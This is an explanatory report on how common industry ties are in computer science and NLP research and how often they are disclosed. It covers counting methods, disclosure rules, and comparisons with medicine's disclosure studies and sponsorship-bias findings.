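# Industry Ties in Computer Science and NLP Research: How Common They Are and How Often They Are Disclosed

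## What an industry tie is and where a paper shows it

An industry tie is any link between a researcher and a for-profit company through employment, funding or collaboration. Examples of researchers with such ties are a staff scientist at Google, a professor whose laboratory is funded by a Microsoft grant, and a doctoral student who interned at Meta last summer. The term applies whether or not the link affected the research. Industry ties are common in computer science, especially in artificial intelligence and in natural language processing (NLP), which builds and studies programs that handle human language. Research in these areas needs large amounts of data and computing power, which companies own, and the same companies use the results in products they sell.

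Several groups of researchers have tried to count these ties. Their results range from a few per cent of papers to about half, largely because they counted different things and looked for them in different places.

### Kinds of tie and places of disclosure

A published paper can show an industry tie in up to four places. The affiliation line, under the authors' names, gives the institution where each author works. In the acknowledgements, a free-form paragraph near the end, the authors thank people and organisations for help and money. A funding statement lists the support for the work in a more standard format. A competing-interests statement lists ties beyond the paper's funding that readers might think relevant. NeurIPS (2026), one of the largest machine-learning conferences, gives examples in its handbook of what belongs in each of these two statements. Graphics processors that a company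 donated for the project go under funding, while a sabbatical at a company, a part-time job or a fee for sitting on a start-up's advisory board goes under competing interests.

| Kind of tie | Where a reader could find it |
|---|---|
| Current employment | Affiliation line |
| Dual post (university and company) | Affiliation line, if the author lists both employers; otherwise the competing-interests statement |
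| Past employment and internships | Competing-interests statement; usually nowhere |
| Grants and gifts | Acknowledgements or funding statement, if the money supported this paper; earlier money usually nowhere |
| Student fellowships | As for grants; after graduation usually nowhere |
| Co-authorship with company staff | Affiliation line of the joint paper; on later papers usually nowhere |
| Consulting and equity (shares in a company) | Competing-interests statement |
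| Free computing, data or model access | Acknowledgements, funding statement or the description of the methods; often nowhere |

Current employment is the easiest tie to see, but only if the author reports it. Hagendorff and Meding (2020), in *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research*, searched the papers of three conferences for company names. They warn that a researcher with both a university and a company post may state only one, which their method cannot detect.

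Ties from earlier years mostly appear on an author's CV rather than in the paper. Abdalla, Wahle and colleagues (2023), in *The Elephant in the Room*, observed that few NLP authors report funding or employment in their acknowledgements, so they searched the CVs and web pages of 681 authors for past and present company jobs, internships, and grants or awards. Abdalla and Abdalla (2020), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, had already done a similar search for computer science professors at four universities. They put company funding for doctoral and postdoctoral years in a separate category and counted consulting and visiting posts as employment. Neither scheme has a category for company shares, so the CV studies miss equity too.

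Support in kind is harder still to trace. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, note that companies also give researchers models, datasets, computing power and expertise, which an author may not think of as funding. According to Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, most scientists know that they should report direct payments and stocks, but they disagree about whether to report past funding, special access to data and collaboration. The essay attributes this to the field's norms rather than to concealment. Some authors named a company as funder and declared no competing interests in the same paper. Companies also fund whole departments, as Abdalla and colleagues note, and no author would list that as a personal tie.

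One comparison suggests that most industry ties leave no public trace, though the true share is uncertain. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) compared the CVs of academics who edit for leading journals with public data, namely funding declarations in published papers and companies' own lists of award winners. The public data showed only 14% of the years in which a given company had funded an editor. This estimate comes from a small group, with a plausible range of 5% to 25%, and may not hold for authors in general. The study calls a tie disclosable if it is of a kind, and from a year, that a venue asks authors to declare. A disclosable tie that appears nowhere in the published paper is an undisclosed tie.

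### Conflict of interest

Readers care about industry ties because a tie may give the author a conflict of interest. In its technical sense, the term describes a person's position and does not accuse them of anything. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) takes its definition from a 2001 book by Michael Davis and Andrew Stark. Under that definition, a person has a conflict of interest if they are in a relationship that requires judgement on someone else's behalf and have an interest that tends to interfere with the proper exercise of that judgement. The interest can be money, a loyalty or an emotion, provided it tends to make the judgement "less reliable than it would normally be". In research, that other person is roughly the reader, who relies on the author to choose fair comparisons and report disappointing results.

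The word "tends" matters because a person can have the interest and still judge well. Bosten and Kleinberg stress that having a conflict does not imply acting on it. They hold that an academic who also has a company affiliation has a conflict by definition. Their count also includes every paper with at least one company author, although the university authors on such a paper may have no company post. They call their approach literal and strict, and accept that others are plausible. It is safest to read their figures as counts of ties.

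Industry ties can also influence researchers who act in good faith. Hagendorff and Meding review studies in which physicians reported that financial incentives did not bias them, although the incentives measurably changed their behaviour. Even small gifts create a wish to return the favour, and people underestimate their own susceptibility. Abdalla and Abdalla expect a gradual effect, in which researchers who often encounter a company's view of a problem in pleasant circumstances come to share it. They do not suggest that a company fellowship will consciously bias a professor ten years later.

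A tie can also accompany favourable results without having caused them. Established scientists with many publications attract company partners, so comparing researchers with and without ties partly means comparing successful researchers with others. Companies can also pick researchers whose topics and methods already suit them, without interfering in their work, which Bak-Coleman and colleagues call "industrial selection" in their 2025 essay. Even if each scientist reports her findings honestly, the literature as a whole becomes skewed, because work that suits the company gets more money and grows faster. A tie on a single paper is therefore weak evidence about that paper, while many ties across a field are a better reason to examine which questions the field does and doesn't study.

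### How computer science publishes

Most sciences publish finished studies in journals, but computer science usually publishes them through conferences, which review full papers and print the accepted ones in their proceedings. In *The Double Bind*, Pranav, Storks and Lauscher (2026) describe how this conference-centred culture causes trouble for NLP researchers at universities that promote staff based on journal articles. It also makes papers easier to count, because the main NLP conferences, workshops and journals put theirs in one open archive, the ACL Anthology. The archive is named after the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs the largest of these conferences.

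Authors generally submit papers for ACL conferences to ACL Rolling Review, a shared reviewing service with recurring deadlines. Each paper gets at least three reviews and a summary judgement from a more senior reviewer. The authors can then submit the paper and its reviews to a conference, which decides whether to accept it. Papers for the conferences' industry tracks go through a separate process, in which reviewers sometimes know who the authors are. Including the industry tracks in a count will presumably raise the number of company authors.

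Review in the main tracks is double-blind, so authors remove from their submissions the lines that would show a tie, and reviewers assess the work without a statement of who funded it. ACL Rolling Review told authors in an earlier call to leave out names and affiliations. NeurIPS tells them to leave out acknowledgements too, and requires the funding and competing-interests statements only in the final version, after acceptance.

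A reviewer can sometimes find an anonymous submission's affiliations by searching for its preprint, a public version that many authors post under their own names on the free server arXiv before the review is over. From 2018, ACL banned posting preprints between one month before submission and the decision. It dropped the ban in 2024 but still required the submitted file to be anonymous. Pranav and colleagues found that by 2025, 47.8% of papers at ACL venues had a preprint online during review. Preprints also make industry ties harder to count, because a preprint and its final version may differ in their affiliations and acknowledgements, and some influential company papers never go to a conference. Gnewuch and Ruas give the example of Meta's report on its language model LLaMA, which appeared only on arXiv.

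Conference organisers also use "conflict of interest" more narrowly, to mean a relationship that bars someone from reviewing a particular paper. To identify these conflicts, NeurIPS requires authors and reviewers to list their recent employers in a profile on OpenReview, the website that handles submissions, and expects them to include sabbaticals and one-day-a-week consulting. That part of the profile is public, so a professor's consulting job may be visible there even if her paper doesn't mention it.

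### How researchers count ties

Most counts begin by extracting text from PDF files, and the extraction programs fail on some files. Bosten and Kleinberg collected 66,924 documents from the ACL Anthology and kept 58,687. They dropped files that had not converted, papers with missing or garbled affiliations, and whole volumes of proceedings that were mixed in with the papers. Acknowledgements are harder to extract than affiliations. Hagendorff and Meding obtained a readable acknowledgements section from 79% of their 6,632 university papers; the rest had none, or had one that the program missed.

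Researchers then separate companies from other institutions, usually with lists of names. Hagendorff and Meding searched for terms such as "University" and "Google", and put a space on either side of "MIT" so that the search would not match "admit". They classed a paper as academic if it contained none of their company names, so a joint paper by a university and an unlisted start-up counted as purely academic. Their method could also find an industry tie where there was none, because their list of companies includes the Vector Institute in Toronto, which Abdalla and Abdalla describe as mainly government-funded.

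Other studies defined industry ties differently. Abdalla and colleagues looked for the 100 largest technology companies on a New York Stock Exchange list, which left out private firms such as OpenAI. Bosten and Kleinberg searched for brand names and for endings such as "Ltd" and "GmbH", which pick up small companies. Gnewuch and Ruas worked from funders' names and classed a funder as industry if it was neither public nor non-profit. "Big Tech", meaning the largest technology companies, has no fixed membership either. Abdalla and Abdalla settled on 14 firms after discussion and a vote.

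The choice of unit can matter more than any of this. A paper may count as industry research if at least one author lists a company, or only if all of them do. Another option is to measure the share of authors instead of papers. Bosten and Kleinberg applied the first two rules to the same NLP papers and got 27.65% and 2.68%. The result under the at-least-one rule also depends on team size. Suppose that one author in twenty works for a company and that teams form at random. The chance that a paper with *n* authors has a company author is then 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 14% for three authors and 34% for eight. If teams grow, the industry share of papers rises even if companies employ no larger share of the field.

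The measured rate of industry ties also depends on the denominator, which can be all papers, only those whose affiliations the program could read, or, in studies of CVs, only the people about whom the investigators found enough information. The last choice assumes that people without a public CV resemble the others. Abdalla and colleagues warn that they may not, because researchers with many ties might be either more or less likely than others to keep their CVs offline.

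### An invented example of 100 papers

The numbers in this example are invented. A conference publishes 100 papers with five authors each, and each paper has at most one of the following kinds of tie.

- On 5 papers all five authors list a company.
- On 20 papers two authors list a company and three list a university. These are mixed papers.
- On 10 papers all authors list universities, and the acknowledgements name a company as funder.
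- On 20 papers all authors list universities, and one of them has a disclosable tie, such as a recent internship, that the paper does not mention.
- On 25 papers all authors list universities, and a search of CVs and award lists turns up no tie.
- On 20 papers all authors list universities, and the search turns up too little information to tell.

| Measure | Calculation | Industry share |
|---|---|---|
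| Papers on which all authors list a company | 5 of 100 papers | 5% |
| Authors who list a company | 65 of 500 authors | 13% |
| Papers with at least one author who lists a company | 25 of 100 papers | 25% |
| Papers with a company author or a named company funder | 35 of 100 papers | 35% |
| Papers with any known disclosable tie | 55 of 100 papers | 55% |
| The same, without the 20 papers that lack information | 55 of 80 papers | 69% |

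A newspaper could accurately report that industry accounts for 5%, 25% or 55% of the papers at this conference.

The disclosure rate is the share of papers with a known tie on which a reader can find that tie. Here it is 64% (35 of 55). If an affiliation line doesn't count as disclosure, since authors supply it anyway, the relevant papers are the 30 with a tie and no company author. Ten of those name the company, a rate of 33%.

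The share and the disclosure rate can also change independently. Suppose the next year's papers have exactly the same ties, but the 20 authors who hadn't disclosed theirs now each add a sentence about them. The disclosure rate rises to 100%, while the true share stays at 55%. Researchers who relied only on the papers' text would report that industry's share had risen from 35% to 55%.

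## Medicine and other fields: how common ties are and how often they go undisclosed

Medicine is the most useful field to compare with computing because outsiders can check what medical authors declare. Drug and device makers in the United States must report their payments to doctors, and the government publishes the reports. Technology companies do not have to report their support for researchers. Medical journals had been asking authors to disclose industry ties for about thirty years when the first reports came out, and authors disclosed very little for the first half of that time.

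### How medical journals came to require disclosure

The *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) introduced the first conflict-of-interest policy at a major medical journal in 1984, under its editor Arnold Relman. According to *Justifying conflicts of interest in medical journals*, by three former NEJM editors (Steinbrook, Kassirer and Angell, 2015), Relman required authors of research papers to report all their financial ties to health companies, and the journal published those it considered significant. In 1990 he barred people with a financial interest in a company from writing editorials or review articles that discussed that company or a competitor. Such articles contain no new data and rest on the author's judgement. The journal narrowed the ban to "significant" interests in 2002, under a later editor.

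In February 2000, the NEJM admitted 19 lapses in following its own ethics policy. Marcia Angell, then its editor in chief, told the Los Angeles Times that the staff had been careless (*Top Medical Journal Admits 19 Lapses of Ethics Policy*).

Other journals adopted policies after 1985, when the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) issued a statement on conflicts of interest. *Declaring financial competing interests* (Hussain and Smith, 2001) examined whether the policies worked, using 3,642 papers, editorials and letters published in five leading journals in four different years between 1989 and 1999. Only 52 (1.4%) declared a competing interest, not counting statements that just named a funder, and 38 of those appeared in 1999. Among research papers, the rate was 3.5%.

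Two earlier studies that Hussain and Smith cite make it unlikely that a low rate of declarations simply means few authors had anything to declare. Krimsky and colleagues investigated the finances of more than 1,000 authors who published in 14 journals in 1992. They found that 15% had a financial tie relevant to one of their publications, and the journals had printed no voluntary disclosures. In 1998 Stelfox and colleagues studied a dispute about the safety of calcium channel antagonists, a class of heart drug. Of the authors who defended the drugs, 96% had financial ties to their manufacturers, compared with 37% of the critics. Only 2 of the 70 articles disclosed the authors' potential conflicts.

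Authors may disclose more when journals ask direct questions than when they make a general request. In 1998 the *BMJ* began asking authors a series of short questions about their finances, and its papers carried far more declarations in 1999 than in 1996. Hussain and Smith think the questions may explain the rise.

By 2009 disclosure had become common, but each journal used its own form, and the same author could report different things to different journals. The ICMJE therefore introduced a common form, which Drazen, Van Der Weyden and colleagues (2009), in *Uniform format for disclosure of competing interests in ICMJE journals*, announced in all its member journals at once. It asked authors for four kinds of information:

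- ties to companies that supported the submitted work, for as long as the work lasted;
- ties to companies that might have an interest in its general area, for the 36 months before submission;
- similar financial ties of a spouse or of children under 18;
- relevant ties that are not financial.

The second item covers much more than funding. A cardiologist who gave a paid talk for a drug company two years ago would have to report it in a paper about a rival's drug, even if the company had nothing to do with the study. After a trial period, ICMJE's *Toward More Uniform Conflict Disclosures* (2010) revised the form. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, which accompanies the standard checklist for reporting clinical trials, recommends that a report give all authors' conflicts and any steps taken to keep those conflicts from influencing the trial.

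### Open Payments

All these forms depend on what authors choose to write. The US Congress created an independent check with the Physician Payments Sunshine Act, part of the Affordable Care Act of 2010. Companies have recorded their payments to doctors since August 2013, and a federal agency publishes the records in a database called Open Payments. Its first release, in 2014, covered five months and listed 4.45 million payments to doctors and teaching hospitals, totaling nearly $3.7 billion, as Steinbrook and colleagues report.

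The database lists payments for meals, travel, consulting, speaking and royalties, and separately lists research payments. Research payments are the largest category by value, according to *Distribution of industry-sponsored research payments to US physician principal investigators* (Su, Hammadeh and colleagues, 2026). Some of this money goes directly to the doctor who leads a study, and some goes through a hospital or another organisation.

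A 2026 review, *Doctors’ Conflict-of-Interest; What it Looks Like and What to do About it*, names only France, Portugal and the United States as countries whose laws require companies to disclose their payments to doctors. Elsewhere, drug industry associations usually run the databases, and many let doctors opt out. In the United Kingdom, companies attribute only an estimated 55% of payments to a named person.

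Open Payments also leaves out students, most other researchers without a medical degree, and doctors outside the United States. In *Potential conflict of interest of SAGES annual meeting presentations*, Chhabra, Madan and Tichansky (2026) checked the speakers and co-authors at two meetings of an American surgical society but had to exclude 57% of the 1,588 names, mostly for these reasons. The companies' reports also contain mistakes. Madan found payments under his own name that probably went to someone else with the same name, and he never had them corrected.

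### Comparing declarations with payments

To check a paper, researchers look up each American doctor among its authors, add up the industry payments from the years before publication, and compare them with the paper's competing-interests statement. They must first decide which payments the author should have declared, and much of the disagreement between studies comes from making that decision differently.

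The broadest checks count almost any payment. One team took 31 reports of clinical trials from *JAMA*, the journal of the American Medical Association, and 31 from the NEJM, all published in 2017. The 118 authors they looked up, all doctors, had received $7.48 million from industry between 2014 and 2016. According to The Independent's account of the team's preprint, 106 of them had received payments, and 86 of those 106, or 81%, had left some undisclosed. Mesa, in *Most Medical Papers Didn’t Disclose Industry Payments*, gives 81% as the share of all authors, but 86 out of 118 is 73%. The payments started at $6.36, a sum few readers would want to know about.

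Excluding small payments does not change the share of undisclosed ties much. *Extent, transparency and impact of industry funding for pelvic mesh research* covers 247 American doctors who wrote studies of a surgical implant, and excludes those who received $100 or less from industry over three years. Of the remaining 149 doctors, 101 stated that they had no conflict and 20 made no statement, which together is again 81%. Of the doctors who declared nothing, 54 each received less than $1,000 in total.

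Authors disclose a much larger share of their ties when researchers count only payments from companies with a stake in the study. Ahn, Woodbridge and colleagues (2017), in *Financial ties of principal investigators and randomized controlled trial outcomes*, checked 195 drug trials published in 2013 for ties between the first and last authors and the company that made the drug. They found 231 investigators with such a tie, and 197 of them had reported it in the paper. The other 34, or 15%, had not, and the researchers found their ties by searching Google, patents, the authors' other papers and an earlier payments database. That search probably missed some ties, especially outside the United States, so 15% is best read as a minimum.

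*Financial Conflicts of Interest in Propensity Score-Matched Studies Evaluating Biologics and Biosimilars* reports a similar result for 21 studies of drugs for bowel disease. Of the 116 authors with relevant payments, 77% had disclosed all of them, 10% some and 13% none. The true disclosure rate may again be lower, because 60% of all the authors in the sample worked outside the United States, where undisclosed payments are harder to find.

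Cole Wayant and colleagues checked whether American cancer specialists who had published the trials behind new drug approvals had fully disclosed their payments from the trials' sponsors. Healio's *One-third of oncologist authors fail to disclose industry payments* (2018) reports that 76.5% of the authors had received industry money and 32% had not fully disclosed it. The 32% amounts to about 42% of those who had received money. In Australia, where the drug industry's association keeps the records, about one in four researchers on 120 drug trials from 2020 left out payments, according to Medical Brief's *Undeclared pharma payments rife among Australian medical researchers*.

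| Source | Authors | Payments counted | Share of paid authors who left something out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahn and colleagues | Lead investigators of drug trials | From the maker of the trial drug | 15% |
| *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Propensity Score-Matched Studies Evaluating Biologics and Biosimilars* | Authors of bowel-disease drug studies | Relevant to the study | 23% |
| Healio | American cancer specialists | From the trial's sponsor | About 42% |
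| Chhabra and colleagues | Surgeons at 2023 and 2024 meetings | Over $10,000 in two years, from any company | At least 50% |
| *Extent, transparency and impact of industry funding for pelvic mesh research* | American doctors in mesh research | Over $100 in three years, from any company | At least 81% |
| The Independent | Doctors in *JAMA* and NEJM trials | Any in 2014 to 2016 | 81% |

Chhabra and colleagues found that large payments also go undisclosed. Of 683 American surgeons, 165 had received more than $10,000 in the two years before the meeting, and about half of these disclosed nothing (82 by the main count, though the abstract implies 80). Of those who did disclose something, 37 left out at least one company that had paid them. The surgeons counted as disclosing nothing include those who said they had no "relevant" ties. Some of them may have been right, since the study did not assess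 whether payments were related to the talks. In an earlier study of the 100 doctors paid the most by ten device makers, nearly two-thirds failed to disclose a conflict in their 2016 publications, according to KFF Health News' *Financial Ties That Bind*.

Two reviews collect older studies that checked authors' disclosures against payment records. *Assessing concordance of financial conflicts of interest disclosures with payments' databases* (El-Rayess, Khamis and colleagues, 2020) found 27 such studies. In the median study, 81% of authors had disclosures that did not match the database, and 43% had disclosed none of their payments. *Discrepancies in self-reported financial conflicts of interest disclosures by physicians* (Taheri, Kirubarajan and colleagues) found 40 studies, 38 of them American. On average, 66% of authors had an undisclosed payment, but the results of individual studies ranged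 from 8% to 99%, so the average is a poor guide to any particular group of authors.

Taheri and colleagues also found that much of what authors left undisclosed was food, drink and travel, and that smaller payments were the most likely to go unreported. Authors failed to disclose about a third of the money they received, although estimates again vary widely across studies. The most common reason authors gave for not disclosing a payment was that it was irrelevant. In nine studies that tested this, a median of 45% of the undisclosed payments were directly or indirectly related to the work.

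El-Rayess and colleagues suspect that many of these checks overstate the problem. They judged each study by seven criteria, including whether the investigators had considered a payment's relevance to the paper's topic and what the journal asked authors to declare. Only three of the 27 studies met all seven. But companies also fail to report payments. In the most careful study, about 24% of companies had not reported payments that authors had declared, so some ties must be missing from both records.

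### Whether industry money goes with different results

The standard evidence on sponsorship is Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), in which Andreas Lundh and colleagues combined 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored drug or device studies with studies that had other sponsors. Industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If 50 out of 100 non-industry studies favoured a drug, we would expect about 64 out of 100 industry-sponsored studies to favour it. Industry-sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable overall conclusions, but Lundh and colleagues rated the evidence for this as low in quality, while they rated the evidence on results as moderate. They had only four papers on harms, too few to show whether industry-sponsored studies differed from the others.

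Sloppy methods do not seem to explain the gap. The sponsored studies did as well as the others on randomisation, follow-up and selective reporting, and better on blinding, which keeps patients and doctors from knowing who gets the drug. However, their conclusions agreed with their results less often. Lundh and colleagues infer an industry bias that the usual quality checks miss. It could arise before a trial begins, for instance if a company compares its drug with a weak alternative. The pattern could also arise if companies mainly pay for trials they expect to succeed.

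Many trials have both an industry grant, which pays for the study, and investigators who personally receive consulting fees. *The ties that bind*, an editorial on Ahn and colleagues' study, gives this overlap as one reason earlier research on personal ties had produced conflicting results. Ahn and colleagues tried to separate the two. Of the 132 trials whose lead investigators had a tie to the drug's maker, 103 (78%) had a positive result, compared with 33 of the 63 others (52%), an odds ratio of 3.23. After they adjusted for whether industry had funded the trial, the odds ratio was 3.57 (1.7 to 7.7), and further adjustment for sample size, trial design and other features barely changed it.

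In the raw figures, positive results were about one and a half times as likely (78% against 52%), which is fairly close to the Cochrane estimate. The odds ratio of 3.57 does not mean they were three and a half times as likely. Among trials without industry funding, the estimate was too imprecise to show whether personal ties mattered. Ahn and colleagues also point out that investigators with ties may never have submitted some of their negative trials to journals.

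Other studies found stronger or weaker associations. Bosten and Kleinberg cite a 2007 analysis of nutrition research by Lesser and colleagues, in which studies funded entirely by industry were about seven times as likely as those with no industry funding to reach favourable rather than unfavourable conclusions. But *Conflicts of Interest and Industry Influence in Randomized Controlled Trials*, a 2026 review of 178 hand surgery trials, found no relationship between conflicts of interest and results that favoured the funder. The association is well supported for drug trials overall, but it may not hold in every specialty.

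### Company authors and funding across disciplines

Hottenrott and colleagues (2021) made the broadest count of company affiliations, covering 22 million scientific articles. Bosten and Kleinberg report that 3.7% of authors with a single affiliation worked for a company. Among authors with more than one affiliation, the share who combined a university with a company ranged from under 3% to 4.6% across disciplines. Both figures are uncertain because over 20% of the affiliations could not be classified. Small companies are presumably harder to recognise than universities, so the true shares may be higher.

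This 3.7% is a share of authors, so it can't be compared directly with the 27.65% of NLP papers that Bosten and Kleinberg found to have a company author. If teams formed at random, about 17% of papers with five authors and 31% of papers with ten would include company staff, or fewer if company staff often write together. Much of the apparent gap between NLP and the rest of science could therefore come from counting papers in one case and authors in the other.

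In medicine, the share of papers with an industry tie depends heavily on the kind of paper. Clinical trials of drugs have the highest rates. Chhabra and colleagues cite a study by Siena and colleagues of 600 highly cited trials from 2019 to 2022, in which 68% had industry funding and half had no other funder. Company employees co-authored 59% of the trials and analysed the data in 47%. The sponsor got a favourable outcome in 89% of the industry-funded trials, but this shows little about bias without the rate for the other trials.

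Personal ties are just as common in cancer research. *Abstracts of the 2024 Canadian Association of Medical Oncologists Annual Scientific Meeting* includes a study by Elsolh, Sikka and Hotte of 25 large trials of immune therapies for bladder, prostate and kidney cancer. In 528 of 656 author entries (80%), the author had received payments from a maker of the drugs. Trinoskey, in *Large language model-assisted study examines conflicts of interest in clinical trials*, describes how a team at Ohio State University used the language model GPT-4o to read the disclosures in trials that the *Journal of Clinical Oncology* published between 2010 and 2025. The team found that 72% of the papers about a medical product had at least one author with a tie to the company involved. The share rose from 70% in the first five years to 77% in the next five, then fell to 72%.

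Systematic reviews, which gather and assess the existing studies on a question, have far fewer declared ties. *Conflicts of interest and industry funding declared in systematic reviews of interventions* covers reviews on six common diagnoses. Outside China, 22% of the 2019 reviews had an author who declared a personal financial conflict, almost the same share as in 2010. No Chinese review had a declared conflict in either year. The share was 50% for Cochrane reviews and 16% for those in other journals. Cochrane's authors may have more ties or report them more fully.

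### Which medical figures to set beside computing

Company authorship allows the most direct comparison, provided that both figures count papers with at least one company author, as the 59% for highly cited trials and the 27.65% for NLP papers do. But Siena and colleagues chose highly cited trials, while the ACL Anthology includes thousands of workshop papers that hardly anyone cites. The most-cited papers in artificial intelligence would be a fairer match for the medical figure.

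Disclosure rates are harder to compare. The 81% figures from medicine are a poor benchmark because they include payments, such as meals, that are too small to appear on a computing researcher's CV. Studies that counted only relevant payments come closer to measuring disclosable ties. In those studies, between 15% and about 42% of authors with payments left something out of their disclosures. This range is meaningful only if the journal asked for disclosure. If a conference doesn't ask for a competing-interests statement, authors who omit one break no rule, and a high rate of undisclosed ties reflects the conference's policy more than its authors' conduct.

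The number of ties a study finds also depends on how many years it covers. Ahn and colleagues found that 58% of lead investigators had a tie to the drug's maker, and they mostly searched only the previous two years. A study that counts every company job or grant in a professor's career will find more ties, even if computer science professors are no closer to industry than doctors are. Ahn and colleagues also counted ties to only one company per trial, whereas studies of computing usually count ties to any large technology company, whatever the paper is about.

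The estimates of sponsorship bias do not apply to computing. A drug trial usually names its main outcome in advance, so an outsider can tell whether it succeeded. Most machine-learning papers propose a method and report that it beats earlier ones on tests the researchers were free to choose. Because nearly every paper reports success, the share of positive results would reveal little about company influence. A comparable study would need another outcome, such as whether independent researchers get the same scores when they rerun a company's tests.

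## The first counts at machine-learning conferences, up to 2021

Researchers were posting informal tallies of company authors at machine-learning conferences by 2017, and larger studies followed from 2020. None of these early counts covers papers published after 2019, so they can't show whether company authorship has kept rising. They are still useful because they show when companies arrived at these conferences. Several counts covered the same conferences but produced different results.

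### Why companies came to the conferences

*The De-democratization of AI* (Ahmed and Wahed, 2020) dates the change to 2012, when a program called AlexNet won the ImageNet contest for identifying objects in photographs. AlexNet used deep learning, which trains large neural networks on many examples, and ran on graphics processors. Few researchers had expected the combination to work so well. Alex Krizhevsky, one of the winners, later recalled that acquisition offers began arriving very quickly.

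Deep learning favoured researchers with a lot of computing power, which companies could afford. Before 2012, the computing power behind leading AI systems doubled about every two years; afterwards it doubled every 3.4 months. Training AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program by Google's subsidiary DeepMind, cost an estimated $35 million, while the robotics laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University, the largest in the world, had an annual budget of $90 million. Companies could also offer salaries that most universities couldn't match. A study cited by Ahmed and Wahed found that large firms hired 180 professors away from North American universities between 2004 and 2018. In 2021, companies worldwide spent more than $340 billion on AI, while US government agencies outside defence allocated $1.5 billion.

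### The informal tallies

After some conferences, researchers and entrepreneurs used the accepted papers to rank institutions on their blogs. Robbie Allen, head of the company Infinia ML, did this for NeurIPS 2017. Google, Microsoft and IBM led his list of companies, according to the AI news site Synced (2017). Google and DeepMind together had 210 authors at the conference, nearly twice the 108 from Carnegie Mellon, the best-represented university.

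Other tallies gave industry's overall share. *Industry and Academic Research in Computer Vision* (Kotseruba, Papagelis and Tsotsos, 2021) collected several of them for NeurIPS and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), and the NeurIPS organisers published their own figure.

| Conference | Who counted | Industry share | What it seems to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2017 | Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher | 20–25% | Papers with at least one company author |
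| NeurIPS 2017 | The organisers | 12% | Authors of submitted papers |
| ICML 2018 | Robbie Allen or Dhruv Guliani | 45% | Papers with at least one company author |
| ICML and NeurIPS 2019 | Gleb Chuvpilo | 22.2% | Papers, or authors' shares of papers |

Industry's share of ICML papers appears to have doubled in a year and then halved. A real change that large is unlikely, and there are several other explanations.

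Different people made these counts in different years. *ICML 2018 a machine learning conference that's reinforcing itself* (2018), a blog post from the company research laboratory NAVER LABS Europe, describes both Karpathy's range and the 45% as "just estimates". It credits the 45%, or about 274 of 621 papers, to Allen, whereas Kotseruba and colleagues credit it to Guliani. The 45% may therefore come from a single count that others have repeated.

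The figures for DeepMind alone also suggest that the two ICML tallies used different rules. DeepMind had 6% of the papers in the 2017 tally and 13% in the 2018 tally. Because the conference grew from 433 papers to 621, DeepMind's count would have risen from about 26 to about 81. DeepMind may have tripled its output in a year, but the second tally may also have included papers that the first would have left out.

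Kotseruba and colleagues describe Chuvpilo's 22.2% as a share of papers, but he may have divided each paper among its authors, so that a paper with three university authors and two company authors added 0.4 to industry's total instead of 1. That would make his figure easier to reconcile with the other counts.

The organisers' 12% comes from NeurIPS's *Opening Remarks*, the slides for the start of the 2017 conference. It appears to describe a random tenth of all submissions, including papers the conference later rejected. On the slides it comes straight after a split into men and women, so it probably also counts people, not papers. A share of 12% of authors is compatible with 25% of papers.

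### Counts that covered many years

Three studies avoided the worst of these problems by applying one method to every year. Ahmed and Wahed covered the most conferences, with ten in AI and 47 in other areas of computer science. Kotseruba and colleagues studied the five main conferences on computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. Hagendorff and Meding studied NeurIPS, ICML and CVPR, the largest of those vision conferences.

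| Study | Papers | How it recognised companies | Share of papers with a company author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmed and Wahed | 171,394 from 2000 to 2019 | Lists of firms, and endings such as "inc" and "gmbh" | 30% at ICML and 35% at NeurIPS in 2019 |
| Kotseruba and colleagues | 14,686 from 2010 to 2019 | Hand-checked names of 473 companies | Over 40% in 2019 |
| Hagendorff and Meding | 10,772 from 2015 to 2019 | 34 names | About 29% over the five years |

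Ahmed and Wahed show their yearly shares only in a graph. The figures for ICML and NeurIPS come from Abeba Birhane's doctoral thesis, *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), which also gives 10% for both conferences in 2005. If 30% is right for ICML in 2019, the informal 45% for 2018 was probably too high. Before 2012, companies were about as common at AI conferences as at the other conferences. Their share then rose at all ten AI conferences and mostly stayed level at the others.

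The 29% figure for Hagendorff and Meding is calculated from their other numbers. Their program recognised a university or a company on 90.2% of the papers, and 6,632 papers had only university affiliations. That leaves about 3,100 papers with a company affiliation.

In all three studies, the growth came mostly from papers that companies wrote with universities. At the vision conferences, the share of these mixed papers rose from 15% to 37% over the decade, while the share written by companies alone stayed between 2% and 6%. Hagendorff and Meding found that mixed papers gained 3.6 percentage points a year (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 4.4), purely academic papers lost 2.9 (2.1 to 3.7), and company-only papers changed by only 0.1. Purely academic papers remained the largest group at all three conferences.

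Larger teams may explain some of the rise, since the average academic vision paper grew from 3 authors in 2010 to 4.5 in 2019. But team size cannot be the main reason, because the share of authors with a company affiliation rose from about 8% to 26%, even faster than the share of papers with at least one such author. The number of companies publishing at these conferences also grew from 20 to more than 200.

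The levels are less certain than the trend, mainly because of the lists of names. To avoid choosing companies that suited their argument, Hagendorff and Meding used only names from earlier tallies on the web, so their list has the same gaps. It lacks Baidu, Samsung and SenseTime, a Chinese image-recognition company. Kotseruba and colleagues found that SenseTime was one of the ten best-connected institutions in computer vision in 2019, yet its joint papers with universities would count as purely academic in Hagendorff and Meding's study.

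The list also errs in the other direction by including the Vector Institute and Data61, which is part of Australia's national science agency. A university paper with a co-author at either one counts as mixed. Kotseruba and colleagues would have classed both as academic, as they did government laboratories and non-profits.

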